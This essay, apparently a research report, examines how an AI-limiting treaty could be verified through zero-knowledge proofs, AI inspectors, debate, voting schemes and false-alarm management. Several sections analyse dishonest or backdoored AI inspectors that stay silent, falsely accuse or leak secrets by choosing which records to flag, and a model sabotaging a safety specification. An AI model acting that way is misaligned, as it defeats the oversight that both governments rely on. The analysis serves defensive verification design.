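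*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, an earlier paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains zero-knowledge proofs with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts those too. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob learns almost nothing about that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. Alice could cheat by preparing one uneven pair, but this works only if Bob happens to leave that pair uncounted.

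The warhead version uses neutrons instead of marbles. An inspector compares a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine with an object that is supposed to be identical. Neutrons pass through each one into an array of detectors. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead brings them all to the same total. A fake leaves uneven totals that the inspector can see.

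The host could preload an array to match a fake warhead, but the inspector chooses at random which array goes with which object. Half the time, the doctored array ends up behind the reference warhead and exposes the fraud. A cheating host escapes detection for *n* rounds with probability (1/2)^*n*, or about 3 percent after five. Glaser (2015) gives a confidence of 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

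In simulations for the marble paper, the comparison detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) then demonstrated the technique on real objects, using detectors without electronics so that neither side had to trust a chip. The test still depends on the reference warhead being genuine, because if it is a fake, identical fakes will pass.

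### Proving what a model computed

In the digital version, the prover shows that it knows secret data *w* such that *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*. The calculation *C*, the input *x* and the result *y* are public. For a request to an American data centre, the public part could be just two hashes, one of the traffic, which China's tap recorded, and one of the approved model's weights. The United States would prove that it has a request, an answer and weights that match those hashes, and that the model with those weights gives that answer to that request. China would learn nothing else, although most current proof systems would also reveal the model's architecture.

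It may seem odd that China could check this with less work than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the prover says that *AB* = *D*, where each table has *n* rows and *n* columns. The usual way of multiplying them again would take *n*³ multiplications. China can instead choose a random list *r* of *n* numbers and check that

*A*(*Br*) = *Dr*,

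which takes only 3*n*². When *n* is 10,000, that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number *p*, a false *D* passes with probability at most 1/*p*, which is about one in two billion for the prime used in Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. Proof systems combine many random checks of this general kind, and zero-knowledge systems also disguise the numbers.

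But such checks need exact arithmetic, and AI chips round their results. Most proof systems so far replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which sometimes gives different answers. Solberg's version of a model with 32 billion parameters picked the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. An honest data centre that ran the original would often fail the check, so it would have to run the whole-number version for its customers. This may be tolerable, because similar versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. The alternative is to reproduce the chip's rounding inside the proof, which Cankaya's draft calls an open and intricate problem.

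### What the proofs cost

The draft illustrates proving time with zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one chip can make about 108 proofs a day, and 100 chips can make about 10,800. If none of those 10,800 proofs fails, the sampling rule gives 95 percent confidence that the false share is no more than 3/10,800, or about 0.028 percent.

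Those 100 chips are 0.05 percent of the fleet in the draft's sampling example, but 0.028 percent of that fleet's 17 billion daily requests would be about 4.8 million false records.

Newer systems need considerably less computation. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic and several outside cryptographers published FlashProve, which hides the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

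| System | Size of the model | Chip time per 1,024 tokens, roughly | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 400 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 23 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 9 seconds | Yes |

The three systems ran on different chips, so the comparison is rough. At FlashProve's speed, 100 chips could make about 940,000 proofs a day. A clean day would then rule out the same fleet having more than about 54,000 false records, instead of more than 4.8 million.

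That figure is optimistic, because by default a FlashProve proof covers one token of the answer and at most 1,024 tokens of text. A prover that altered only a few words of a long answer would usually go undetected. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard. Proving still takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*), so proving every request remains infeasible.

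Producing many proofs can also expose a model's secret weights. Solberg estimates that Sable, which isn't zero-knowledge, would reveal them after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve can safely use one commitment to the weights for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. With 24 proofs to a batch, the 100 chips would reach that limit in about 18 days. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without this limit. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes far less computation and produces its evidence in milliseconds, but it reveals some of the weights each time, which a state guarding its best model would be very unlikely to accept.

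China wouldn't have to trust Anthropic to use FlashProve, because only the program that checks the proofs has to be sound. The program that makes them can be complicated or even corrupt. Lean has confirmed the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol, but FlashProve's developers have only tested the code. AI-written proofs could be used to verify it. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used two AI provers to verify this kind of cryptographic code, though their method also requires trusting the tools that translate the code into Lean.

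Two other parts of the base remain. The proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can find two files with the same hash, and a country that secretly broke one of these assumptions could forge proofs. China also still needs its tap, because a valid proof about an invented request doesn't show what the data centre did.

Zero-knowledge proofs could also cover an AI inspector's verdicts. The United States would prove that the agreed inspector, given the record behind a particular hash, answered "no violation", without showing China the record. FlashProve proves only a single token, but that matters less here because a verdict can be one token long. The system would need to hide the text instead of the weights, and to handle much longer records. Even then, the proof would show only that the inspector gave this verdict, so if a backdoor made the inspector give a false verdict,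 the proof would still be valid.

### Proving that a training run stayed under a limit

Training is harder, because a large run repeats a large calculation millions of times. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that training with zero-knowledge proofs would take about 500,000 times as much computation. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang think they can reduce the trainer's overhead to between 2 and 10 percent by proving only random samples. Their design has four main steps.

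1. Before the run, the company publishes hashes of its training procedure, its data and the starting weights, along with a ceiling on the total number of operations.
2. During the run, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while taps hash the traffic between machines.
3. An auditor picks a training step and some random numbers from it. The company repeats the step and proves that those numbers follow from the procedure it committed to. With 4,605 numbers, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 percent of them is about 10^−20.
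4. Each proof also updates a running total, *F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + the operations in step *t*, and fails if the total exceeds the ceiling.

The auditor would learn the ceiling, the number of layers in the model and its approximate size, but not its architecture, data or weights. A claim like "fewer than 10^24 operations" suits a proof because it has an exact meaning.

Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable prototype to take about three years and list 13 open problems. In June 2026 they wrote that nobody had demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation of how to adjust the weights) for a model with even a million parameters. They consider this proof the riskiest step because failure would mean redesigning the whole scheme. In October, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reported proofs related to training for models of up to 13 billion parameters,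 which took at most 131 seconds. Each proof covered a challenge of 512 tokens, whereas large training runs use trillions.

The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, which together account for much of current frontier development. The ceiling applies only to the run the company declares, so a company could train a model in secret, then declare its weights as the starting point of a small, legal run. To prevent this, the proof would also have to show that the starting weights came from an agreed random process.

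### Guaranteed safe AI and its specification problem

Some researchers want to go much further and prove that an AI system is safe. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others set out this programme, called guaranteed safe AI, in 2024. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. The proof may show only that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below some limit.

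If a treaty used this approach, then before starting a project, a developer would have to supply a proof that the project was permitted, and both governments could check the proof in minutes.

The main objection is that nobody can write the specification. "Dangerous AI development" has no formal definition, and the same improvement to a training program might be used for a weather model or a forbidden one. A proof checker couldn't have settled the Plan A regulators' dispute over models that keep learning after release. Worse, if the two governments agreed on a bad definition, the checker would accept valid proofs that dangerous projects complied with it.

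The model of the world raises a similar problem. Engineers can test whether a RISC-V chip behaves like its mathematical model, but they have no comparable test for a model of how people and institutions would respond to a new AI system. The programme is therefore much more convincing for monitoring equipment than for the effects of AI on society.

Its supporters could reply that AI will soon write specifications as well as proofs. That would help with tedious details, but a dishonest model would have good reason to sabotage the specification, because a kernel can't catch one that is slightly too loose. More investment in proof tools won't necessarily help either. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a newsletter sympathetic to the programme, warns that the venture capital flowing into formal methods "doesn't turn into AI security gains by default".

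Proving something narrower, such as compliance with a limit on the number of operations, is more promising than trying to define danger. Such a limit will sometimes allow dangerous work and forbid harmless work, but the parties can negotiate it in advance, which is easier than arguing about each project after an accusation.

A treaty could also forbid every model that isn't on an approved list. Whether a data centre ran a listed model is an exact question that a proof can settle. People would still have to judge which models to list, but they could take weeks over each one instead of ruling on 17 billion requests a day. However, harmless new models would have to wait for approval. The list also wouldn't stop someone from using an approved model for forbidden research, because the proof would be just as valid whatever the model was helping to build.

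## AI inspectors whose verdicts still require judgement

Suppose an engineer at an American company asks an approved model to make a training program run 20 percent faster, and China selects the record for checking. The hashes match, and rerunning the model gives exactly the recorded answer. The treaty allows the work if the program trains a weather model, but forbids it if the program trains a more powerful successor to the model that answered. The model's arithmetic is the same in both cases, so China can't use recomputation or a zero-knowledge proof to determine which it was.

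*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests several treaty rules that depend on meaning in this way. Governments might ban the use of AI for fraud, covert influence campaigns or weapons development. They might require approval for each new system before anyone uses it, even inside the company that built it. They might also require models to reason in words that people can follow, and someone would then have to judge whether the words reflect what the model is doing. The draft describes using an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to defend against.

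People could decide which new models to approve. But if China checks 10,000 records a day and each takes ten minutes to read, it would need about 200 full-time readers, all of whom would see American secrets.

### How an inspector would work in the audit room

Once the audit room's computers have confirmed that a record is genuine, an AI inspector would read the request, the answer and the text of the rule, then return a verdict. It would often need other records too, because the engineer's earlier requests might reveal what the program is for. To find them, it would have to rely on the American list of which hashes belong together. If the engineer opened a new account for each question, the inspector would see only some of the related requests. The prover may also write its submissions to manipulate the inspector.

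If the audit room's three computers all run the same inspector, their verdicts should be identical, so a mismatch suggests a fault or tampering. But a backdoor in that inspector would corrupt all three verdicts. If each party brings its own inspector, a backdoor in one doesn't affect the others, but uncompromised inspectors will sometimes reach different verdicts on a borderline case, so a mismatch is much weaker evidence of a fault or tampering.

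### Judging a job by its power use

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an inspector that Hausenloy and Li built. A Claude model reads telemetry (measurements of a chip's power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory and workload) and doesn't need to read any requests. It returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals it relied on. In a demonstration, it classified jobs as training or inference and by model size.

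*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* gives some idea of how accurate such evidence can be, though it uses a purpose-built classifier instead of a language model. The classifier identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy overall, in tests covering 20 families of tricks for disguising training, nine kinds of chip, and five rounds of competition between monitor and evader. But the study also reports accuracy as low as 43 percent, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how the classifier would perform against a state that had studied it.

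Telemetry reveals few secrets and could help China choose which jobs to examine more closely. But it can't distinguish a weather model from a forbidden successor model if training them uses the chips in the same way.

### Yes-or-no questions about private files

An inspector has to read files to judge what a project is for. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a way to do this without showing the files to the verifier.

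1. The prover hashes every file before the audit, so any later change would be obvious.
2. The verifier's AI model breaks a broad question into narrow ones and sends them one at a time.
3. The auditor, another AI model, runs in a secure part of a processor that is meant to keep out even the computer's owner. It searches and opens the prover's files.
4. It answers True, False, Unsure or Error, and a simple filter blocks anything else.
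5. The prover receives a full explanation. The verifier gets a copy too, but only the prover can decrypt it.

Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. When asked whether the code did what the paper described, the system answered yes for 18, partly for two and no for one. The exceptions looked correct when Rowstron checked them by hand. When Rowstron paired each project with a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system answered no all 21 times. It also found that a limit on the number of questions, described in a draft of Rowstron's paper, was missing from Rowstron's code.

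The system was less consistent on the vaguer questions of whether each project seemed complete and tested, whether it was of prototype or production quality, and whether it used cryptography correctly. Swapping the papers shouldn't have affected these answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. In one case the system had judged a project complete and tested, although another AI tool found that its source files were empty shells.

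The question "Was this research forbidden?" is closer to the vague questions than to the one about matching a paper. Treaty drafters could replace it with narrower questions, such as whether the code changes how a model above a certain size is trained. Narrower questions are easier to answer consistently, but they also give the prover a more precise boundary to work around.

The tests used Google's Gemini, which received the files over the internet, and Rowstron only simulated the secure processor. Under a treaty, the auditor would have to run inside the audit room. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes, which is reasonable for approving a research project but far too slow for checking thousands of records a day.

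### A model as the neutral third party

Two parties who don't trust each other can sometimes give their secrets to someone they both trust. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) that a capable AI model could take that person's place. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private user data insecurely. The regulator and the company agree on a model, its exact instructions and the only permitted outputs, "YES" and "NO". The model then reads the company's code and database.

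The model must keep no memory between cases, and information must leave only through the agreed channel. Engineers can work towards both by wiping the machine and restricting its connections. The model must also be capable and trustworthy, and establishing that is the problem the parties started with. Shumailov and colleagues say that all three conditions can only be partly met so far. They also accept that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, partly because instructions in ordinary language are imprecise.

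Their own experiment may illustrate this. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check whether a network's points had been coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35 percent of the time, and identified just 14 percent of the correct colourings. But the instructions numbered the colours 1 to 3 and then gave an example numbered 0 to 2, so a model that applied them literally would have rejected many correct answers. Today's models are far more capable, but an ambiguous treaty rule could cause the same problem. The model more often wrote a correct program for checking the colours, which suggests leaving exact questions to ordinary software.

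Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version of the idea for tasks that need longer answers, such as answering questions about a confidential document. A long answer can reveal secrets, so a second model reads each one and rewrites any that do. The processor signs hashes of the model, the inputs and the output. Every answer takes the same time to produce, so the timing reveals nothing.

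Duddu and He report negligible leakage, but they used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to remove paraphrased secrets and to judge whether any remained. The model may therefore have missed the same secrets both times. Their system also requires everyone to trust the chip makers, which rival states are unlikely to do. A one-word verdict is much easier to check for leaks because a simple filter is enough.

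### Patterns across many conversations

An inspector that reads one record at a time could miss a forbidden project split into a hundred harmless-looking requests. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) looks for patterns across conversations instead. A Claude model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and Claude describes each group. Staff can then study the descriptions without reading the conversations.

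On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the categories with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In real use, it exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. It also showed that Anthropic's automated safety filters had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

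Clio is much less suitable for delivering verdicts. Tamkin and colleagues say that it can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic doesn't punish users based on Clio's groupings alone. A treaty could use a similar system to decide which records an inspector should read. Its summaries would have to stay in the audit room, because they can leak private information, as *CLIOPATRA* (2026) warns.

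### What a short verdict prevents

A dishonest inspector could leak the prover's secrets, stay silent about a violation or accuse an innocent prover. Limiting its output to a short verdict helps only with leaks.

Each question in Rowstron's system has four possible answers, so an answer can carry two bits of information and a session of 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits. That isn't enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key, but four sessions could leak one, so the limit has to apply to all sessions together.

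An inspector that marks each of 10,000 records a day "violation" or "no violation" could in theory send 10,000 bits, but it would have to flag about half the records. Suppose it can get away with exactly three false accusations a day. Its only freedom is in choosing which three records to accuse, which carries

log₂ C(10,000, 3) ≈ 37 bits,

where C(10,000, 3) is the number of ways to choose three records from 10,000. Sending a research idea of 3,000 bits would take about 80 days.

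Explanations make leaks much easier. The confidence level and list of signals from Hausenloy and Li's inspector would help people assess its verdict, but would also give it more room to hide a message. Rowstron's encrypted explanation is a good compromise because it lets the accused see the reasons without showing them to the accuser. The accused could later unlock the explanation to contest a finding, but would have little reason to unlock one that supported the accusation.

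A short verdict does nothing about silence or false accusation, since either takes only one word.

### Three inspectors and a vote

Suppose the United States, China and a third party each supply an inspector. Each inspector misses 10 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent records, and their errors are independent. Under majority rule, they detect a violation if all three flag it or exactly two do:

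0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

They falsely accuse an innocent record with probability

0.01³ + 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 ≈ 0.0003.

The table compares this with reporting a violation when any one inspector flags it, or only when all three do. Each cell gives the share of violations detected, then the share of innocent records flagged.

| Votes needed | All three honest | One always silent | One always accusing |
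|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9%; 3.0% | 99%; 2.0% | 100%; 100% |
| Majority | 97.2%; 0.03% | 81%; 0.01% | 99%; 2.0% |
| All three | 72.9%; 0.0001% | 0%; 0% | 81%; 0.01% |

A single dishonest inspector can accuse the prover in every case if one vote is enough, or block every finding if the vote must be unanimous. Of the three rules, only majority rule still works in both situations, but with considerably more errors. A silent inspector raises the share of violations missed from 2.8 percent to 19 percent, and an accusing one raises the number of false alarms per 10,000 innocent records from about 3 to about 199.

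Both rivals might cheat. If the American inspector always clears American records and the Chinese one always flags them, their votes cancel out and the third party's inspector decides every case. The system then detects 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent records, just as the third party's inspector would alone.

Planted violations would soon expose an inspector that was always silent, but not one that stayed silent only when a violation mattered. Majority rule would still detect only 81 percent of those violations. The table also assumes independent errors, so shared blind spots would make the results worse than it shows.

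The audit room releases a verdict only if all the inspectors' verdicts match. This rule was designed for recomputation, where honest computers should agree exactly. Three honest inspectors with these error rates would disagree on 27 percent of violations and 3 percent of innocent records. If every disagreement led to an investigation, one inspector that always accused could trigger investigations of nearly every innocent record. For questions of judgement, releasing only the majority's verdict and keeping the individual votes sealed would be better.

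### Letting rival models argue

The parties could also have their models argue the case before a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides who is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, so the judge could reach the right answer without being able to find it alone.

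In the 2024 paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether debate between AI models helps a less informed judge find the right answer. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48 to 76 percent.

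This would suit an audit room fairly well. China's model could argue that the faster training program was for a forbidden successor, and the American model could argue that it was for weather forecasting. A simple program could check every quotation against the hashed records. The judge could be a smaller model that both countries had tested more thoroughly, and it would have to examine only the disputed passages.

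Debate works less well if one side has a much better model. In 2025, Engels, Baek and colleagues calculated in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* how often weaker models could successfully oversee one that was 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. The success rate was 51.7 percent in a debate game and 10.0 percent in a game about finding backdoors in code. Even debate's success rate of about half is poor protection for a country whose models are well behind its rival's.

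A dishonest debater can also break its case into so many difficult steps that an honest opponent can't find the false one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, also from 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in which one debater divides a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without far more computing power than a dishonest one, provided the answer doesn't depend on tiny differences in those estimates. Some disputes about the purpose of research might fail that condition, because the same few lines of code could support either explanation.

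A debate also can't supply missing evidence. If the engineer never wrote down what the program was for, the judge will still have to guess, even if both debaters argue honestly.

### Checking old records with newer models

A better inspector could examine the stored records again years later. Suppose one American record in a thousand involves forbidden research, disguised so well that today's inspector would recognise it only 10 percent of the time. If China checks 3,000 records, it has about a 26 percent chance of catching a violation. If a later inspector recognises 60 percent of such violations, checking 3,000 of the old records would give China about an 83 percent chance.

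Checking again with a newer model also gives some protection against backdoors because, as with Wheeler's test for compilers, the defender can choose the second tool after the attack. But the prover shouldn't supply the newer model, because it knows what its old records contain and could train the model to overlook a phrase that already appears in them.

The parties would have to agree to apply each rule as they understood it when the research was done. Otherwise a newer model might flag as a violation research that both governments had considered legal. The parties would also need to keep the records secure for years. Rerunning inspections would produce new false alarms.

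The main weakness is delay. The prospect of being caught in three years might deter a government that values the treaty, but it would do little to deter one that expects a decisive advantage within six months.

### How much honesty each arrangement needs

| Arrangement | What the verifier still has to assume |
|---|---|
| One AI inspector on one computer | Both the inspector and the computer are honest |
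| The same inspector on three computers, with matching verdicts required | The inspector is honest, and so is at least one computer |
| Three different inspectors and a majority vote | At least two are honest; if the rivals' inspectors cancel out, the third party's is honest |
| Debate before a weaker judge | The judge is honest, and at least one debater can find and defend the truth |
| Later checks of stored records | The prover has kept the records, the later inspector is honest, and its verdict comes in time |

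In each case, the inspector or judge also has to be competent, and the evidence has to contain enough information to settle the question.

Majority voting is the most practical option for two rivals, because each can get a useful verdict even if it expects the other's inspector to be biased. But it also creates a very strong incentive to corrupt the third party's inspector, so both countries should help choose and test that inspector, and China should be able to have a different inspector recheck the stored records later.

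## False alarms and the response to them

If violations are rare, even a very accurate inspector will be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose American data centres run a million workloads a day, and one of them breaks the treaty. China's inspector catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of innocent workloads. It will still flag about 1,000 innocent workloads a day, so the chance that any given alarm is right is

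0.95 / (0.95 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1 percent.

China could add a second, equally accurate inspector and count an alarm only when both flag the workload. The formula for correlated monitors, applied to false flags, shows that how much this helps depends almost entirely on whether the two inspectors make the same mistakes.

| Inspectors | Violations flagged per day | Innocent workloads flagged per day | Chance that an alarm is right |
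|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.95 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Two, with independent errors | 0.90 | 1 | 47% |
| Two, with an error correlation of 0.5 | 0.93 | 500 | 0.2% |

A correlation of 0.5 isn't especially pessimistic, since Hossain and colleagues measured 0.56 among three leading models, though on ordinary questions. One violation a day is also a high rate. If the United States broke the treaty once a year, even two independent inspectors would raise about 365 false alarms a year, and only about 0.25 percent of alarms would be correct.

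China may learn more from the total number of alarms than from any single one. If one inspector flags an average of 1,000 innocent workloads a day, the daily count will usually vary by no more than about 60 from that average. A secret project that ran 100 forbidden workloads a day would add 95 alarms, which would stand out within a few days. But this method works only while the false-alarm rate stays steady, and a popular new product could easily shift it by 10 percent.

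### What a false alarm costs

The prover pays for halted work. Baker and colleagues list a precautionary pause as a possible response to ambiguous evidence, but warn that it could be expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, the rental price they use in another calculation, pausing 100,000 H100s for a day would waste $4.8 million of computing time. Customers would also lose any service they relied on.

A false alarm can also delay the use of a finished model. Under one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, hardware encrypts a newly trained model, and the prover can't use it until the verifier releases a key. The verifier could withhold the key while the two sides resolve an inconsistency. If the agreement collapsed before the verifier released the key, the prover would presumably have to train the model again.

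Investigations also expose secrets. Unusual research is more likely to look suspicious than a request to summarise a contract, so human reviewers would see a lot of the work that the United States most wanted to protect.

Both sides suffer if they lose confidence in the agreement. Reviewers who have dismissed thousands of alarms may dismiss a real one, and politicians who never liked the treaty can cite the number of alarms as proof of cheating. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's authors, describes the breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than a covert project. If that is right, a monitor that catches slightly more cheating but makes many more false accusations could make everyone less safe.

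The worst outcome of a false alarm is an attack on a country that has done nothing wrong. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Rivals could mistake a false alarm for evidence of such a bid. Plan A would make sabotage easier by deliberately leaving data centres vulnerable, and Friedman warns that this could lead to their rapid destruction during a false alarm. A country with exposed data centres has more reason to strike first than one with nuclear missiles hidden at sea, which can wait to see whether a warning is real because its missiles would survive an attack.

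### Alarms provoked on purpose

Some false alarms would be deliberate. A prover could run harmless jobs that look suspicious, much as the researchers in the sandbagging game gave honest models odd habits. If this doubled the number of alarms, reviewers would have half as much time for each. The prover would also learn which disguises the inspector sees through, and could complain that the monitor was useless.

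A verifier could abuse alarms in the opposite way. If each alarm entitles China to see more of the record, China has a reason to supply an inspector that flags whatever Chinese intelligence wants to read. A third party that wanted the treaty to fail could also rent chips in an American data centre and submit requests that looked like forbidden research.

A limit on the number of investigations would restrain a greedy verifier by making it save them for its strongest suspicions, but it would also reward a prover for producing decoys. If China may open 20 investigations a year and the inspector raises 365,000 alarms, China can investigate only about one alarm in 18,000.

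### Cheating, fault or bug?

An exact check, such as comparing hashes, avoids most of these false alarms because honest records nearly always match. But the check can't identify the cause of a mismatch, a limitation called the attribution problem. The prover may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the auditing software may contain a bug.

Suppose auditors recompute 96,000 requests a month, and an honest prover's hardware and software produce an average of three unexplained mismatches. The two countries agree to investigate only if there are eight or more in a month. If faults occur independently, an honest prover will reach that threshold by chance about once in seven years. A prover whose cheating adds an average of seven mismatches will reach it in 78 percent of months. One that adds an average of two will reach it in only 13 percent of months, but probably at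 least once in a given year.

In a fleet that answers 17 billion requests a day, two extra mismatches correspond to about 350,000 false records a day, so a small allowance for honest faults can hide a large amount of cheating.

Investigators can do better by studying the mismatches themselves. An error caused by a flipped bit should disappear when the calculation is rerun on another chip, while one caused by a software bug should return under the same conditions. A secret extra request might produce rounding differences typical of a larger batch. These signs are not conclusive if a state has practised imitating faults. Still, the parties could test the system together before the treaty takes effect and agree on what its ordinary failures look like.

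Even proof of a violation may not show who committed it. The culprit could be a customer, the company that rents out the chips or the host government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies and host governments to report violations, since both should notice a violation before a foreign verifier does. If a company reports its customer, the customer is probably to blame. If it fails to report something it should have noticed, suspicion falls on the company too. That suspicion seems fair when the violation is a large training run, but less so when it is a few forbidden questions among billions of innocent ones.

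### How excuses weaken deterrence

The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell use the term covert adversary for someone who will cheat only if they can probably avoid getting caught. Let *d* be the chance of detection, *L* the penalty and *G* the expected gain from cheating. The threat of detection deters a covert adversary when

*d* × *L* > *G*.

If the chance of detection is 95 percent, the penalty is 10 and the gain is 4, cheating isn't worthwhile, because the expected penalty is 9.5.

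But detection leads to a penalty only if the verifier rejects the prover's excuses. If it rejects them 40 percent of the time and otherwise accepts that the hardware failed, the expected penalty falls to 0.95 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.8, which is less than the gain from cheating.

The verifier could refuse all excuses, but then it would punish honest provers too. Let *e* be the chance that a prover which keeps the rules gets punished anyway. Honesty is the better choice only if

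(*d* − *e*) × *L* > *G*.

If *e* is 60 percent, the left side is 0.35 × 10 = 3.5, and cheating is worthwhile again. A state that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to comply and might leave the agreement.

Raising the penalty helps in both cases, up to a point. A state that expects to gain permanent dominance by cheating may not believe that anyone could punish it afterwards, so deterring it depends on catching the violation early.

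### Earthquakes and the test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so an inspector sometimes had to visit the site. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven.

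Suppose there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year and an inspector could always recognise a test site. If one of the tremors was a secret test, seven random inspections would find it 14 percent of the time and three would find it 6 percent of the time. If five were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 55 percent with seven inspections and 28 percent with three. Neither quota would reliably catch a single test, but a series of tests would be much riskier under a quota of seven than under a quota of three.

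No such calculation could settle how much risk was acceptable. Daley describes both quotas as political judgements, and the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Supporters could reply that the cavity would be hard to dig and that a country caught cheating would face serious consequences. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

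An AI treaty could fail in the same way if its opponents treat every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is impossible. Daley recommends joint technical tests before governments commit themselves to positions. A group of scientific experts spent two decades on such work for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI negotiators wouldn't have that long, but a few months of joint testing could at least let them measure false alarms instead of guessing about them.

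### Targets for missing plutonium

Nuclear safeguards, the checks that civilian nuclear material hasn't gone into weapons, have explicit targets for both missed detections and false alarms. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as an amount from which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. It defines a high probability of detection as 90 percent and says inspectors usually limit the probability of a false alarm to 5 percent or less.

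These targets are hard to meet together at a large plant. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the standard error of its measurements is 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. If the errors follow a normal distribution, keeping false alarms to 5 percent means ignoring apparent losses below 1.64 × 80 kilograms. To have a 90 percent chance of exceeding that threshold, the real loss must be larger by another 1.28 × 80 kilograms. The smallest loss that meets both targets is therefore

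(1.64 + 1.28) × 80 ≈ 234 kilograms,

or about 29 times the amount that worries the agency. Cutting false alarms to 0.1 percent would raise this to about 350 kilograms. Inspectors can't solve the problem by choosing a better threshold, so they also use seals, cameras and more frequent measurements.

When a finding is ambiguous, the IAEA often has the plant repeat its inventory of nuclear material, which Baker and colleagues note is slow and costly. That may be acceptable for a few alarms a year. But with a million AI workloads a day, the IAEA's target false-alarm rate of 5 percent would mean 50,000 alarms a day, so an AI treaty can't simply adopt it.

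### Iraq

Iraq shows how a missed violation can make a later false alarm more likely. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Having missed it, governments were understandably reluctant to believe later Iraqi denials.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. UN weapons inspectors returned the following month and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found no stockpiles, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Searches after the invasion also found none, and a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons.

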